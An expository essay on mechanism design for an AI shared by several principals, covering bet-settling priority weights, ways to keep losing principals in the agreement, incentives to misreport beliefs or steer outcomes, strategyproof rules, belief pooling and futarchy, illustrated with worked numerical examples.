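Their evidence for the combined model is indirect. They chose one trader's degree of pessimism so that the model would match a short-term pattern in US stock returns, and the model then matched a long-term pattern well too. The village study assumed that households had the same beliefs. Neither study shows how firms or states would behave after losing a bet through a shared AI.

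### Ways to keep the loser in

The principals could make the agreement binding, for example by giving up the power to switch the AI off or withdraw their chips. They could then settle bets in full. But a principal who cannot withdraw also cannot stop an AI that is pursuing a badly specified objective. And if the principals are states, no higher authority could reliably hold them to their promises.

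Partial enforcement may be enough to keep a principal in the agreement. In *Optimal Dynamic Risk Sharing when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, Koeppl (2005) lets two people pay for a system that would punish either of them for leaving. If a little punishment costs almost nothing and each further increase costs more, they should use it whenever the threat of leaving prevents them from sharing risk fully. They should never rely on it alone, so their shares must still shift at times to keep both in. In an example with two income levels, the best amount to spend on enforcement rises as their prospects become more unequal. By the same logic, a shared AI would need the most enforcement after it had settled several bets in one principal's favour.

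Deposits could also enforce the agreement. If Alice and Bob each put down a deposit worth more than 8, and would forfeit it by switching off the robot, the loser of the cake bet would have no reason to switch it off. Someone they both trusted would have to hold the deposits.

A floor under each weight doesn't prevent principals from leaving, but it gives them less reason to. Suppose two firms with logarithmic utility share a pool of chips, start with equal weights, and disagree about the law as Alice and Bob do. Based on its own beliefs, each firm values the full bet as much as a guaranteed 61% of the pool. A floor of 30% lowers this only to 59%, still well above the 50% each would get without betting. If the law actually has an even chance of passing, the full bet is worth a guaranteed 40% to each firm, and the bet with a floor is worth 46%.

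The floor has a less obvious drawback when the principals want the same thing, such as a cure. A floor of 30% would make the AI keep giving Bob's theory that much weight after the evidence had all but ruled it out, which might waste experiments. A fixed floor can also be too low to keep a principal whose alternatives improve, or higher than necessary for one with no alternatives. Tying the floor to each principal's fallback would solve this second problem, but it would reward principals for improving their alternatives to the agreement.

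Finally, the principals could make smaller bets, as in the previous section. If the robot settled the cake bet with a probability of 60% and otherwise halved the cake, the loser would expect 8 after seeing the colour, just enough to make staying worthwhile, and the winner would expect 26. Beforehand, each would expect 24.2, down from 27. The robot would have to hold the lottery after the last moment at which anyone could switch it off, because otherwise a loser who was also unlucky in the draw would still leave.

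For an AI that runs for years, the equivalent is to reduce the effect of every observation, for instance by using the square root of each likelihood ratio. If Alice's prediction about the new law were four times as accurate as Bob's, her weight relative to his would then only double. This gives up some of the expected gain from every bet, including bets that would never have led anyone to leave the agreement. It also only delays the problem, since a principal who keeps predicting worse will still lose nearly all their weight after twice as many observations.

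## Can a principal gain by misreporting beliefs or steering events?

A bet-settling AI has to know what each principal believed beforehand, and usually it can find out only by asking. The cake example shows that a principal can gain by lying about those beliefs, even though the weights reward accurate predictions. A conference reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought otherwise, and praised the rule because it "eliminates the problem of cheating".

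### Alice lies about the cake

Bob is 90% sure that the cake is green, as before, but Alice is now only 70% sure that it is red. They start with equal weights, and the robot updates the weights using the probabilities they report. Bob reports honestly. The table shows the outcome of each report Alice could make, with expected utilities calculated from each person's true beliefs.

| Alice's reported chance of red | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
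|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | All to Bob | Halved | 6 | 21 |
| 5% to 20% | Halved | Halved | 20 | 20 |
| 20% to 55% | All to Alice | Halved | 27 | 18 |
| Above 55% | All to Alice | All to Bob | 21 | 27 |

If Alice honestly reports a 70% chance that the cake is red, she gets all of a red cake, Bob gets all of a green one, and she expects 21. If she reports 50%, her weight after a red cake drops from 0.88 to 0.83, which still gets her all of it. Her weight after a green cake rises from 0.25 to 0.36, which gets her half. She now expects 27, while Bob expects 18 instead of 27.

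A report between 20% and 55% is best for Alice whatever she believes, because no other report gives her more cake in either case. Her best report therefore depends on Bob's prediction and reveals nothing about her own. She needs a rough idea of what Bob will report, but the theorem already assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs.

Bob can misreport too. If both report 50%, the robot always halves the cake, and neither can gain by changing only their own report, provided the robot also halves the cake when there is a tie. Each then gets 20, whereas they would have got 21 and 27 if both had reported honestly.

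In other cases Alice would exaggerate her confidence instead of hiding it. If Bob were only 58% sure of green, honest reports would lead the robot to halve the cake whatever its colour. By reporting 90%, Alice could turn this into a winner-takes-all bet worth 21 to her and 17.4 to Bob.

Critch ranks honest reporting as the second hardest of six problems that the theory leaves open. Principals could lie about more than probabilities. For example, Alice might overstate her fallback option to win a larger initial weight, or adjust her stated beliefs to make the AI's decisions seem more important to her than they are.

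### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

The reviewer's view has some basis in the theory of *scoring rules*, which reward a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. According to *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023), a rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the highest expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the quadratic and logarithmic rules as common examples.

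The logarithmic rule gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If Alice believes 70% and reports r, her expected score is

0.7 · log r + 0.3 · log(1 − r).

The slope, 0.7/r − 0.3/(1 − r), is zero only at r = 0.7, so honesty is best.

In logarithms, and before rescaling, the rule for updating Alice's weight is

log(new weight) = log(old weight) + log P_A(o).

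The last term is her logarithmic score. The logarithm of the ratio of her weight to Bob's is also a proper score, since it only subtracts Bob's score, which she cannot change. She expects this logarithm to be 1.03 if she reports honestly and 0.95 if she reports 50%. But Alice cares about cake, and a higher weight helps her only if it crosses one of the robot's thresholds. The reviewer would be right if she cared about the logarithm instead.

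Even with logarithmic utility, a principal can gain by misreporting its beliefs. The two firms from earlier sections share a computing pool in proportion to their weights, which start at 0.9 and 0.1. The large firm believes a new law has a 20% chance of passing, and the small firm believes it has an 80% chance. If the small firm is honest, the large firm does best by reporting 48%. Its share if the law passes rises from 69% to 84%, while its share if the law fails drops only from 97% to 96%. The small firm has much less to gain by lying, and its best report if the large firm is honest is 75%.

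The difference arises because rescaling divides by the total weight, which the large firm's report strongly affects. Honesty is therefore nearly optimal only for a principal with logarithmic utility, a divisible resource and a small share of the total weight. An AI with thousands of such users might come close to meeting these conditions, but one shared by two states would not.

The robot could instead reward Alice separately for her forecast using a logarithmic score, but the reward would have to be very large. Reporting just under 55% gains her 6 units of utility and lowers her expected score by only 0.047, so each unit of score would have to be worth at least 127 units of utility. If Alice reported honestly, the reward alone would then make her 108 units better off with a red cake than with a green one, more than the value of three whole cakes. If she truly believed 56%, lying by just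 over one percentage point would gain her 8.8 units, and no practical reward could deter it.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules for experts who want a particular decision, such as employees whose forecasts guide their company's strategy. The rules offset the expert's stake in the decision. This may work for a hired expert, but a principal joins a shared AI because of that stake, so fully offsetting it would remove the principal's reason for joining.

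Forecasting contests have a similar problem with thresholds. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that a tournament with cash prizes for the top few places encourages people to distort their probabilities and withhold information. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, study forecasters who misreport to look more skilled because they want to be hired. The best deterministic test in their model uses a single prediction, made at a well-chosen time. A shared AI that used such a test would have to ignore most of the evidence about who predicts well.

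### Could a different rule make honesty safe?

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) worked out which rules are strategyproof when people differ in both beliefs and values. Each person reports a probability for every state of the world and a value for every outcome, and the rule picks a plan that specifies an outcome for each state. There are at least three outcomes, and nobody can pay anyone else. If everyone has the same favourite plan, the rule must pick it.

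They prove that such a rule must give somebody their favourite outcome in every state. It can take account of beliefs only when deciding who controls which states, and only in limited ways:

- It can fix in advance who controls each state.
- It can let one person choose the set of states they think most likely from a fixed menu, and give the rest to a second person.
- It can give two people default sets of states and let them swap if both prefer to.

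A rule can use different methods for different groups of states, but the outcome in any one state never depends on more than two people.

These rules can't choose compromises. In one of Bahel and Sprumont's examples, a city council must choose an airport site. Ann values sites a, b and c at 1, 0.99 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.99 and 1. Site b would give them a total of 1.98, but a strategyproof rule always picks a or c, for a total of 1. If it chose b here, it would also have to choose b when Ann and Bob barely preferred it to their worst site, and one of them could then gain by lying.

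The only strategyproof rule that always gives a Pareto-optimal plan is dictatorship, where one person's favourite plan always wins. A bet-settling AI with positive weights for several principals always chooses a Pareto-optimal plan but isn't a dictatorship, so if it has to handle every possible combination of beliefs and values, someone will sometimes gain by lying.

The AI can avoid this result if it already knows enough about what people want. A robot that knows Alice and Bob both want cake can ignore their reports and either always halve the cake, or always give it to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Neither person can then gain by misreporting. But always halving the cake rules out bets that both would welcome, and always allocating it by colour keeps the bet even if they come to agree that both colours are equally likely, when both would rather halve the cake.

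People may also not realize that honesty is their best strategy under a strategyproof rule. A rule is *obviously* strategyproof if the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying, so nobody has to work out what the others might do. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, show that dictatorship is the only obviously strategyproof rule in Bahel and Sprumont's main model.

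### Learning from what people do

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) models a robot that watches several principals carry out a task, infers their rewards, and then acts to maximise the total. The paper applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies that if the principals care only about what the robot does later, the robot can rule out manipulation only by using a lottery over two kinds of rule. One kind allows only two possible outcomes, and the other lets a single principal choose from a menu.

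In a small grid world, Fickinger and colleagues calculated how one person could mislead the robot by exaggerating their likes or dislikes through their actions. The calculation was quick, so the difficulty of working out a good lie does not protect the robot from being misled. In Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), an earlier version of the work, this person gained by misleading the robot when the other person wanted something different, but not when their interests were close.

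People have less reason to mislead the robot if what they do while it is watching has real consequences for them. Let β be how much a person cares about those consequences relative to the robot's later actions. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, honesty is always best when β is greater than M. Smaller stakes also help. In plurality voting with three voters and three options, a voter has some reason to lie in a third of all possible sets of preferences when only the result matters, but in only a ninth when voters also receive the option they vote for.

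The drawback of this honesty is that the robot serves individuals instead of the group while it learns. Honest choices may also reveal only people's favourites. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total but is nobody's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that rewards a person only for choices they haven't made before, which leads them to reveal their whole ranking. In the worst case, the best possible total is still larger than the robot's by a factor that grows roughly with √(M log M), where M is now the number of options.

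In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a person who compares responses to train a model gains by misreporting their preferences. Two raters judge responses on two features. The first rater cares only about the first feature, and the second only about the second. Response A scores (0.5, 0.5) on the features, and response B scores (0.75, 0). If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, B wins. The first rater's utility then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

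Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But any fully strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by lying, can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total welfare when there are k raters. With ten raters, such a method could therefore lose 90% of the achievable welfare.

Their compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median on each feature. If three raters' values are 1, 2 and 9, changing the 9 to 100 leaves the median at 2. Under further assumptions about the available policies, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons, and halving that gain takes about four times as many comparisons. With many raters and enough data, the policy also approaches the best one. This could suit an AI that serves a large public,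 but a median doesn't help with only two principals, such as Alice and Bob.

All three lines of work on preventing lies thus give up some welfare for honesty. The two on learning from people's choices also deal only with values, so they don't show how to elicit beliefs.

### Making a prediction come true

A principal who reports honestly can still cheat by changing what happens. Suppose Alice can secretly dye the cake red after signing the agreement. She then gets all of it. If the cake was originally green, she gains even if the dye spoils most of it.

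If Bob knew that Alice would do this, he would also predict red, the weights would stay equal, and the robot would halve the cake. The danger comes when one principal can influence events in ways the others don't know about or underestimate. Bob expects 27 from the bet if both report honestly and Alice doesn't dye the cake, so he should refuse the bet and take an even split if he thinks she is more than about 26% likely to dye it.

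*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) describes the same danger in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will be released may encourage sabotage.

Bet-settling gives the largest rewards for events that the other principals thought unlikely, including disasters. In an earlier example, Alice thought a serious accident was ten times as likely as Bob did, so an accident would multiply the ratio of her weight to his by ten. This gives her an incentive to let one happen, perhaps just by neglecting a precaution, even though her warning was sincere and correct.

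Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 60% chance has an expected logarithmic score of −0.67, but can raise it to 0, the maximum, by predicting the event with certainty and making sure it happens. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that such rules can reward experts for manipulating the world when predictions influence events, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* considers experts who advise on a decision. An expert scored on accuracy has a reason to push for whichever action has the most predictable results, but this incentive disappears if several experts compete for a fixed total reward. Priority weights also have a fixed total, but principals care about the AI's decisions as well as their scores, so they would still have reason to interfere.

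The weight formula takes the AI's own actions as given, so they never count as evidence, but the principals' actions can, because they are part of the world the AI observes. If a principal dyed the cake red, the AI would treat the colour as a success for Alice's prediction.

The AI could extend the formula to condition on the principals' actions too. If the robot saw Alice dye the cake, it would compare how likely each principal had thought a red cake would be if someone dyed it red. Both would have thought it nearly certain, so the weights would not change. But this works only for interference that the AI can detect.

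Principals can also influence which evidence the AI collects. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Alice gives each of 20 compounds an 80% chance of passing a test, Bob gives each 40%, and both treat the results as independent. Alice secretly runs all the tests, and ten compounds pass. If she persuades the AI to repeat only those ten, each pass doubles the ratio of her weight to Bob's, for a total increase of 1,024 times. If the AI tested all 20, the ten failures would each divide the ratio by three, and Bob would end up with about 58 times her weight. The formula takes the AI's choice of tests as given, so it would not correct for Alice's selection.

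### Defences

The simplest defence is to keep the weights fixed when a principal can control the event. For the cake, this means always halving it, so Alice and Bob lose the gains from an honest bet. This rule is harder to apply when a principal has only partial control. For example, a firm can lobby for a law without being able to decide whether it passes, and a state can affect its economic growth without being able to set the growth rate.

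Excluding such events may also discard useful knowledge. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about how a vote will go but can also influence it. The AI could still use the staffer's forecast to choose its actions without giving the staffer more weight for being right. The staffer would then gain no weight by steering the vote, but might still have other reasons to mislead the AI.

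Paying principals enough to remove the temptation could be expensive. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, a mechanism that never rewards harmful actions may cost about n times as much as one that sometimes does.

Another option is to cap how far one observation can shift the weights. If an accident could only double Alice's weight relative to Bob's, instead of multiplying it by ten, she would gain less from letting it happen. The cap matters most for unlikely events, where a principal has the most to gain from steering, but it also weakens the penalty for a principal who badly misjudged a real danger.

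When a decision is all or nothing, the cap's effect depends on where it is set. With equal starting weights, the robot gives someone the whole cake only if the ratio passes 2 to 1. A cap below 2 therefore rules out the bet, while a cap of 3 leaves both the bet and Alice's reason to report 50% in place. A principal who controls when evidence comes out could also evade the cap by releasing it in parts. Three partial clues that each multiply the ratio by 1.9 together have almost the same effect as one observation that multiplies it by 7. A limit on the total shift over a year would be harder to evade.

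The AI could also check stated beliefs against behaviour. If a firm says a law has an even chance of passing but has already spent heavily to prepare for it, the firm may be lying, or it may just be cautious, because people act on what they fear as well as what they expect. Past behaviour is most informative if the principal didn't know anyone would use it to set the weights.

Once principals expect an audit, they can change their behaviour to match their lies, so faking the behaviour must carry a penalty. An auditor who suspected Alice could make her bet at the even odds she stated, with the auditor choosing her side. If she had to bet on green, her true beliefs would imply an expected loss of 40% of the stake. The stake would have to be at least 15 units, half the value of the whole cake, to cancel the 6 units she gains by lying. Bob couldn't audit Alice this way by betting on his own beliefs,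 because he would take green and leave her with red, the side she wants.

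## Can shared values be separated from disputed beliefs?

An AI could keep its principals' priority weights fixed and deal with their factual disagreements separately. It would combine their probabilities into a single set, use that set to calculate everyone's expected utility, and maximise the weighted sum. Evidence would then change the AI's predictions but not the weights. In the cake example, a robot with equal weights would always halve the cake.

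### What the group has to give up

Alice and Bob would each have preferred their bet to half a cake, so this robot overrides a choice they agree on. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, showed that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They set four conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
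- If all the members give an event the same probability, so does the group.
- The group's choices are always Pareto-optimal, judged by each member's own beliefs and values.

Only one kind of procedure meets all four, and it copies a single member's probabilities and ignores everyone else's.

Later proposals each drop or weaken part of this list. Critch and Russell keep Pareto-optimality but no longer separate beliefs from values, since their AI pairs each principal's utility with that principal's own probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the separation, but require the group to follow a shared preference only when the members also agree on the probabilities that the choice depends on. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) counts agreement only when the members have the same beliefs about everything, because people can share one belief for conflicting reasons. For example,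 voters might all expect Brexit to harm the economy, some because they think the government's advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong.

### Averaging or multiplying

Suppose Alice gives a compound a 90% chance of working and Bob gives it 50%. *Linear pooling* takes the average, 70%. *Geometric pooling* multiplies the probabilities, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

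√(0.9 × 0.5) / (√(0.9 × 0.5) + √(0.1 × 0.5)) = 0.75.

In odds form, Alice's 9 to 1 and Bob's 1 to 1 pool to 3 to 1, because the geometric mean of 9 and 1 is √9 × √1 = 3. If one member's beliefs should count for more, the square roots are replaced by unequal powers that add up to 1, with the larger power on that member's odds.

Now a test of the compound comes out positive. Alice and Bob agree that a positive result occurs 80% of the time if the compound works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Alice's probability that the compound works rises to 97.3%, and Bob's rises to 80%.

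| Order | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update on the test | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Update each person's belief, then pool | 88.6% | 92.3% |

The test result multiplies everyone's odds by four. If Alice's odds were a and Bob's were b, their pooled odds go from √(ab) to √(4a × 4b) = 4√(ab), which is also a fourfold increase. Averaging their probabilities instead would not generally multiply the pooled odds by four.

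A group's decision can depend on whether it averages its members' beliefs before or after they learn new information. In an example from Dietrich, two men are considering a duel. Each expects to win and both want to fight, but a group that averages their utilities and beliefs scores the duel at −0.75, compared with 0 for not fighting. They then learn that the second man lacks the superior weapon he was counting on. If each man updates his beliefs and the group then averages them, the duel scores −0.19 and the group refuses. If the group instead updates the average it had already formed, the duel scores 0.08 and it accepts. Geometric pooling gives 0.01 in either order. With averaging, also called linear pooling, someone who could delay the news might therefore control the decision.

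Dietrich's theorem applies to groups that follow expected utility theory, update by Bayes' rule, respond continuously to their members' views, and respect agreement among people with identical beliefs. As long as the members' values stay the same, such a group must add up utilities with fixed weights and pool beliefs geometrically. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities, so Bob could have most of the influence over forecasts and half the influence over goals. The theorem excludes cases with exactly two possible states, where other rules also qualify. The compound example has four states, because the compound may or may not work and the test may or may not be positive.

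This is a strong argument for geometric pooling if the AI will keep asking its principals what they believe. But an AI that averages their beliefs once, at the start, and then does its own updating is also a consistent Bayesian. It also gives more weight to the beliefs of whoever predicted the evidence better. Alice had given the positive test a probability of 74% and Bob 50%, so the AI's updated probability of 90.3% is a mixture of their new beliefs in which her share has risen from 50% to about 60%. This is the likelihood rule from bet-settling, applied to beliefs instead of priorities. If Alice and Bob wanted only a cure, this AI would act exactly as Critch and Russell's does. If they wanted different things, it would give more weight to Alice's beliefs but not to her goals.

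With geometric pooling, Alice's influence over the forecasts would never grow. If she correctly gave a daily event a probability of 60% while Bob insisted on 50%, the pooled forecast would stay at 55%, while the AI that averaged at the start would approach 60%. The two orders can also agree under linear pooling. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is sufficient for the members to start with some probabilities they agree on and for all new information to concern that common ground. All members then predict the new information equally well, so their shares of the average should not change.

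Another drawback of geometric pooling is that its result depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose the compound could fail by being toxic or by being too weak. Alice splits her 10% chance of failure into 9% for toxic and 1% for too weak, and Bob splits his 50% into 5% and 45%. Their chances of success are still 90% and 50%, but the pooled chance rises from 75% to 83% because they disagree about how the compound would fail. Linear pooling, which averages their chances, gives 70% either way. Dietrich replies that people's own beliefs also tend to change when they become aware of new possibilities, so linear pooling isn't fully robust in practice either.

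Extreme claims are a bigger problem when principals can gain by exaggerating. If Alice said 99.99% instead of 90%, the average would rise only from 70% to 75%, but the geometric pool would jump from 75% to 99%. If she said 0%, the geometric pool would also be 0%, whatever Bob thought. Neither formula penalizes her for a false report, whereas a market would.

### How futarchy works

*Futarchy* is a system of government in which people vote on what they want and bet on how to get it. The economist Robin Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that it grew out of his 1999 article on using markets to advise decisions. Alice and Bob's consortium could use it as follows.

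1. The principals vote on a measure of welfare. Suppose they choose an index of research results, from 0 to 100, to be calculated in five years.
2. Someone proposes a policy, such as spending the next 1,000 hours on the first compound.
3. Two markets open in a contract that pays one cent for each point of the index. Trades in one market count only if the consortium adopts the policy, and trades in the other count only if it rejects the policy.
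4. At a set time, the consortium compares the prices. If the contract costs 62 cents in the adoption market and 55 cents in the rejection market, it adopts the policy.
5. The rejection market closes and its traders get their money back.
6. Five years later, the index stands at 68. Everyone who holds an adoption contract receives 68 cents, so a trader who bought at 62 cents makes a profit of 6.

The priority weights go into the index. If Alice's results make up 60% of it and Bob's 40%, those shares stay fixed however well either of them predicts. A good forecaster earns money instead, and can use it to move later prices. The traders don't have to be principals, so this system drops Hylland and Zeckhauser's first condition as well as the fourth.

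### Causes and clues

The price of 62 cents reflects what traders expect the index to be if the consortium adopts the policy. That may differ from what the policy would achieve, which is what the price is meant to show. Suppose the principals will see a confidential pilot study before they decide. Traders know that adoption would mean the pilot went well, so they pay more for adoption contracts even if the extra 1,000 hours would make no difference.

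The blogger Dynomight made this objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* in June 2025. Conditional markets estimate the probability of a result given that a decision happens, but a decision-maker needs the probability given that someone makes it happen. The "do" in Critch and Russell's formula marks this distinction. Ordinary markets raise the same difficulty. In 2026, *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, used election prices to estimate that a candidate called Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. The estimate assumed that the news behind the price changes mainly affected whether Platner would drop out, and did not separately affect the party's prospects.

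Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped, and its contracts pay a dollar for heads. If traders may find out which way B always lands before the market closes, they should pay more for B, because if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

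Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this market. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B's price rose to 90%, though everyone knew its chance of heads was 59%. The market therefore violated even Hylland and Zeckhauser's third condition, that a group should adopt a probability its members all share.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this. If a low final price cancels all bets, a payout cannot depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so two traders who disagree only about those cases should bid the same amount, even though they believe different things about the policy.

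Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in such examples, but considers the flaw minor and avoidable. The bias arises when information comes out after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. In Bailey's market, the price was wrong at first but correct at the close, after the coin's nature was public.

A later version of the puzzle has no announced closing time. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and a 1-in-30 chance that someone reveals coin B's nature. Half the time, the market closes first. A contract on coin B then stays valid in 79.5% of cases and pays a dollar in 59%, so it is worth about 74 cents. Choosing coin B wrongly here lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the same bias can lead to a larger loss. If coin B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, its contract would still be worth about 62 cents, and a market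 that closed before the reveal would choose it over coin A, which has a 60% chance of heads.

Hanson's remedy is to use market prices at each possible decision time to choose among coin A, coin B and waiting, so that no news can arrive between the price and the decision. He also recommends letting people with inside information trade, and announcing decisions just before making them. An AI can follow such a timetable more reliably than a government can, but its principals may still withhold their pilot studies.

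The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias would survive all this, because the market's decision is itself evidence about economic conditions. In its example, a proposal would build a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Traders may believe that a market would approve such waste only in good times. That belief raises the price of contracts that pay out if the bull is built, so the market approves the bull even though everyone knows it does harm.

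This depends on nobody being able to reverse the decision. Suppose a welfare index will be 60 in good times and 40 in bad, and the bull lowers it by 1. If traders link approval with good times, approval contracts cost 59 and rejection contracts cost 40. A trader who knows that times are good can buy rejection contracts until their price passes 59. The market then rejects the bull, and those contracts pay 60. A commenter on Dynomight's essay similarly argues that the distortion weakens when a bid could change the decision. The distortion remains a danger when information is scattered and no single trader has both the knowledge and the money to reverse the decision. According to the essay on the bull, the bias is also likely to be worst in such cases, which are the ones where a market would be most useful.

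### Deciding at random

If the AI sometimes chose by lottery, those choices would reveal nothing about the state of the world. Randomness can also help prevent dishonest forecasts. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who uses a market to choose between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert thinks A's chance is 70% but agrees with the market about B. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, since B's forecast was already right. If the expert pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert gets paid for improving A's forecast.

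The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm had already shown that no scoring rule can make such experts honest if the manager always picks the action that looks best. Chen and colleagues extend this result by showing that experts who consider one prediction at a time have a strict incentive to be honest only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The market can then divide the reward for each forecast by the probability of the action it concerns. A forecast about an action with a 5% chance earns 20 times the usual reward, but only one time in 20, so the expert's average reward doesn't depend on how likely each action is.

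This has two drawbacks. First, the AI must sometimes take an action it expects to be worse. With prices of 62 and 55, taking the worse option one time in 20 would lower the index by only 0.35 points on average, but few principals would accept a 5% chance of releasing a system that the market's traders judged dangerous. Second, the sponsor of the market must be able to cover very large payments, because its largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance of an action shrinks towards zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid the lottery by using other forecasters' predictions as a substitute for results that nobody can observe.

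*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals a market would have accepted. Failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. Random rejection should give sound estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates for adopted changes could still be biased.

The critic of the bronze bull thinks that small amounts of randomness achieve little. If a market approves the bull in 90% of good times, deciding 5% of cases by coin toss lowers that figure only to 88%, so approval is still a strong clue that times are good. Letting bets count only after a coin toss would instead give traders a reason to estimate the policy's true effect. But if a coin toss decides only 1% of cases, and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the rest, a firm that wants a contract could bid up its own price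 and win in 79% of cases while putting its money at risk in only 0.5%. It would break even on average if it risked about 158 times the contract's value.

That calculation assumes payments of ordinary size. If the market multiplied them as Chen and colleagues propose, the firm's average loss from false bids would be as large as in an ordinary market, and traders who corrected the price would have a matching reward. However, their proof assumes that experts don't care which action the manager takes, and the principals of a shared AI do care.

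### Who trades, and on what measure

Hanson usually argues that manipulators, like the noise traders discussed earlier, put up money that attracts better-informed traders, who profit by correcting the price. In *What about the issue of out-of-band financial rewards skewing the betting process?*, an exchange on his blog, a reader objects that wealthy traders may all lean the same way. For instance, most of them own shares and would gain from a policy that raises share prices. A shared AI with two rich principals and few outside traders would be especially vulnerable to this problem.

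The informed traders also need enough reward to make trading worthwhile. The Manifold newsletter points out that someone who can earn 4% in a savings account has little reason to tie up money for years in a bet with an even chance of being cancelled. The newsletter also disputes Hanson's view of manipulation, citing a study done on Manifold.

Choosing the welfare measure may be the hardest step for a group with conflicting aims. If Alice and Bob have to decide how much of the index should reflect each laboratory's results, they are bargaining over weights again. A vote wouldn't help much with only two people, and in a larger consortium a majority could leave out a minority's results. An outsider must also be able to measure the index by a fixed date, which rules out the principals' own reports of their utility.

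The choice of measure can also bring back disputed beliefs. A principal might vote to count clinical trials because they expect more trials to lead to more cures. If they are wrong, a market that works as intended will still select policies that increase the number of trials without leading to more cures. The consortium could avoid this by measuring cures directly, but cures might take decades to appear, and traders would not be paid until then.

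### Trials so far

There is little evidence on whether futarchy makes good decisions. Manifold's users followed market prices in a rock-paper-scissors match and beat an opponent called Tumbles four games to three. Random play would win such a match half the time, and the newsletter doesn't present the result as a serious test.

Ford's internal markets in the mid-2000s came closer to real use. Employees traded on whether possible car features would interest customers if the company tested them. High prices were roughly accurate, but low and middling prices were much too optimistic. One possible explanation, from the essay on the bronze bull, is that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign that it had merit. A simpler one is that Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those markets instead of paying out at zero. Traders would then have had less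 reason to bet against weak ideas.

Several cryptocurrency projects, including Optimism and MetaDAO, have begun experimenting with futarchy, often to award grants or adjust their rules. Many measure welfare by the price of the project's own token, which everyone can observe and most members want to raise. Even the critic of the bronze bull thinks this may be a good use, because a token's value depends so much on confidence that a policy which only signals confidence can raise it. But *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to push the price of "pass" contracts above "fail" contracts without creating matching value for token holders. The defences it describes need human reviewers, so these markets cannot yet safely run unsupervised.

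Software agents could serve as the traders that a small consortium lacks. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a choice and learned from the rewards of a decision market. Chen and colleagues' proof requires traders with no stake in the decision, and agents trained only to earn market rewards meet that condition. If Alice and Bob each supplied their own agents, the condition would fail again. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using markets to make real decisions as a hard problem, in part because even a neutral trader with full information can sometimes profit by causing a worse choice.
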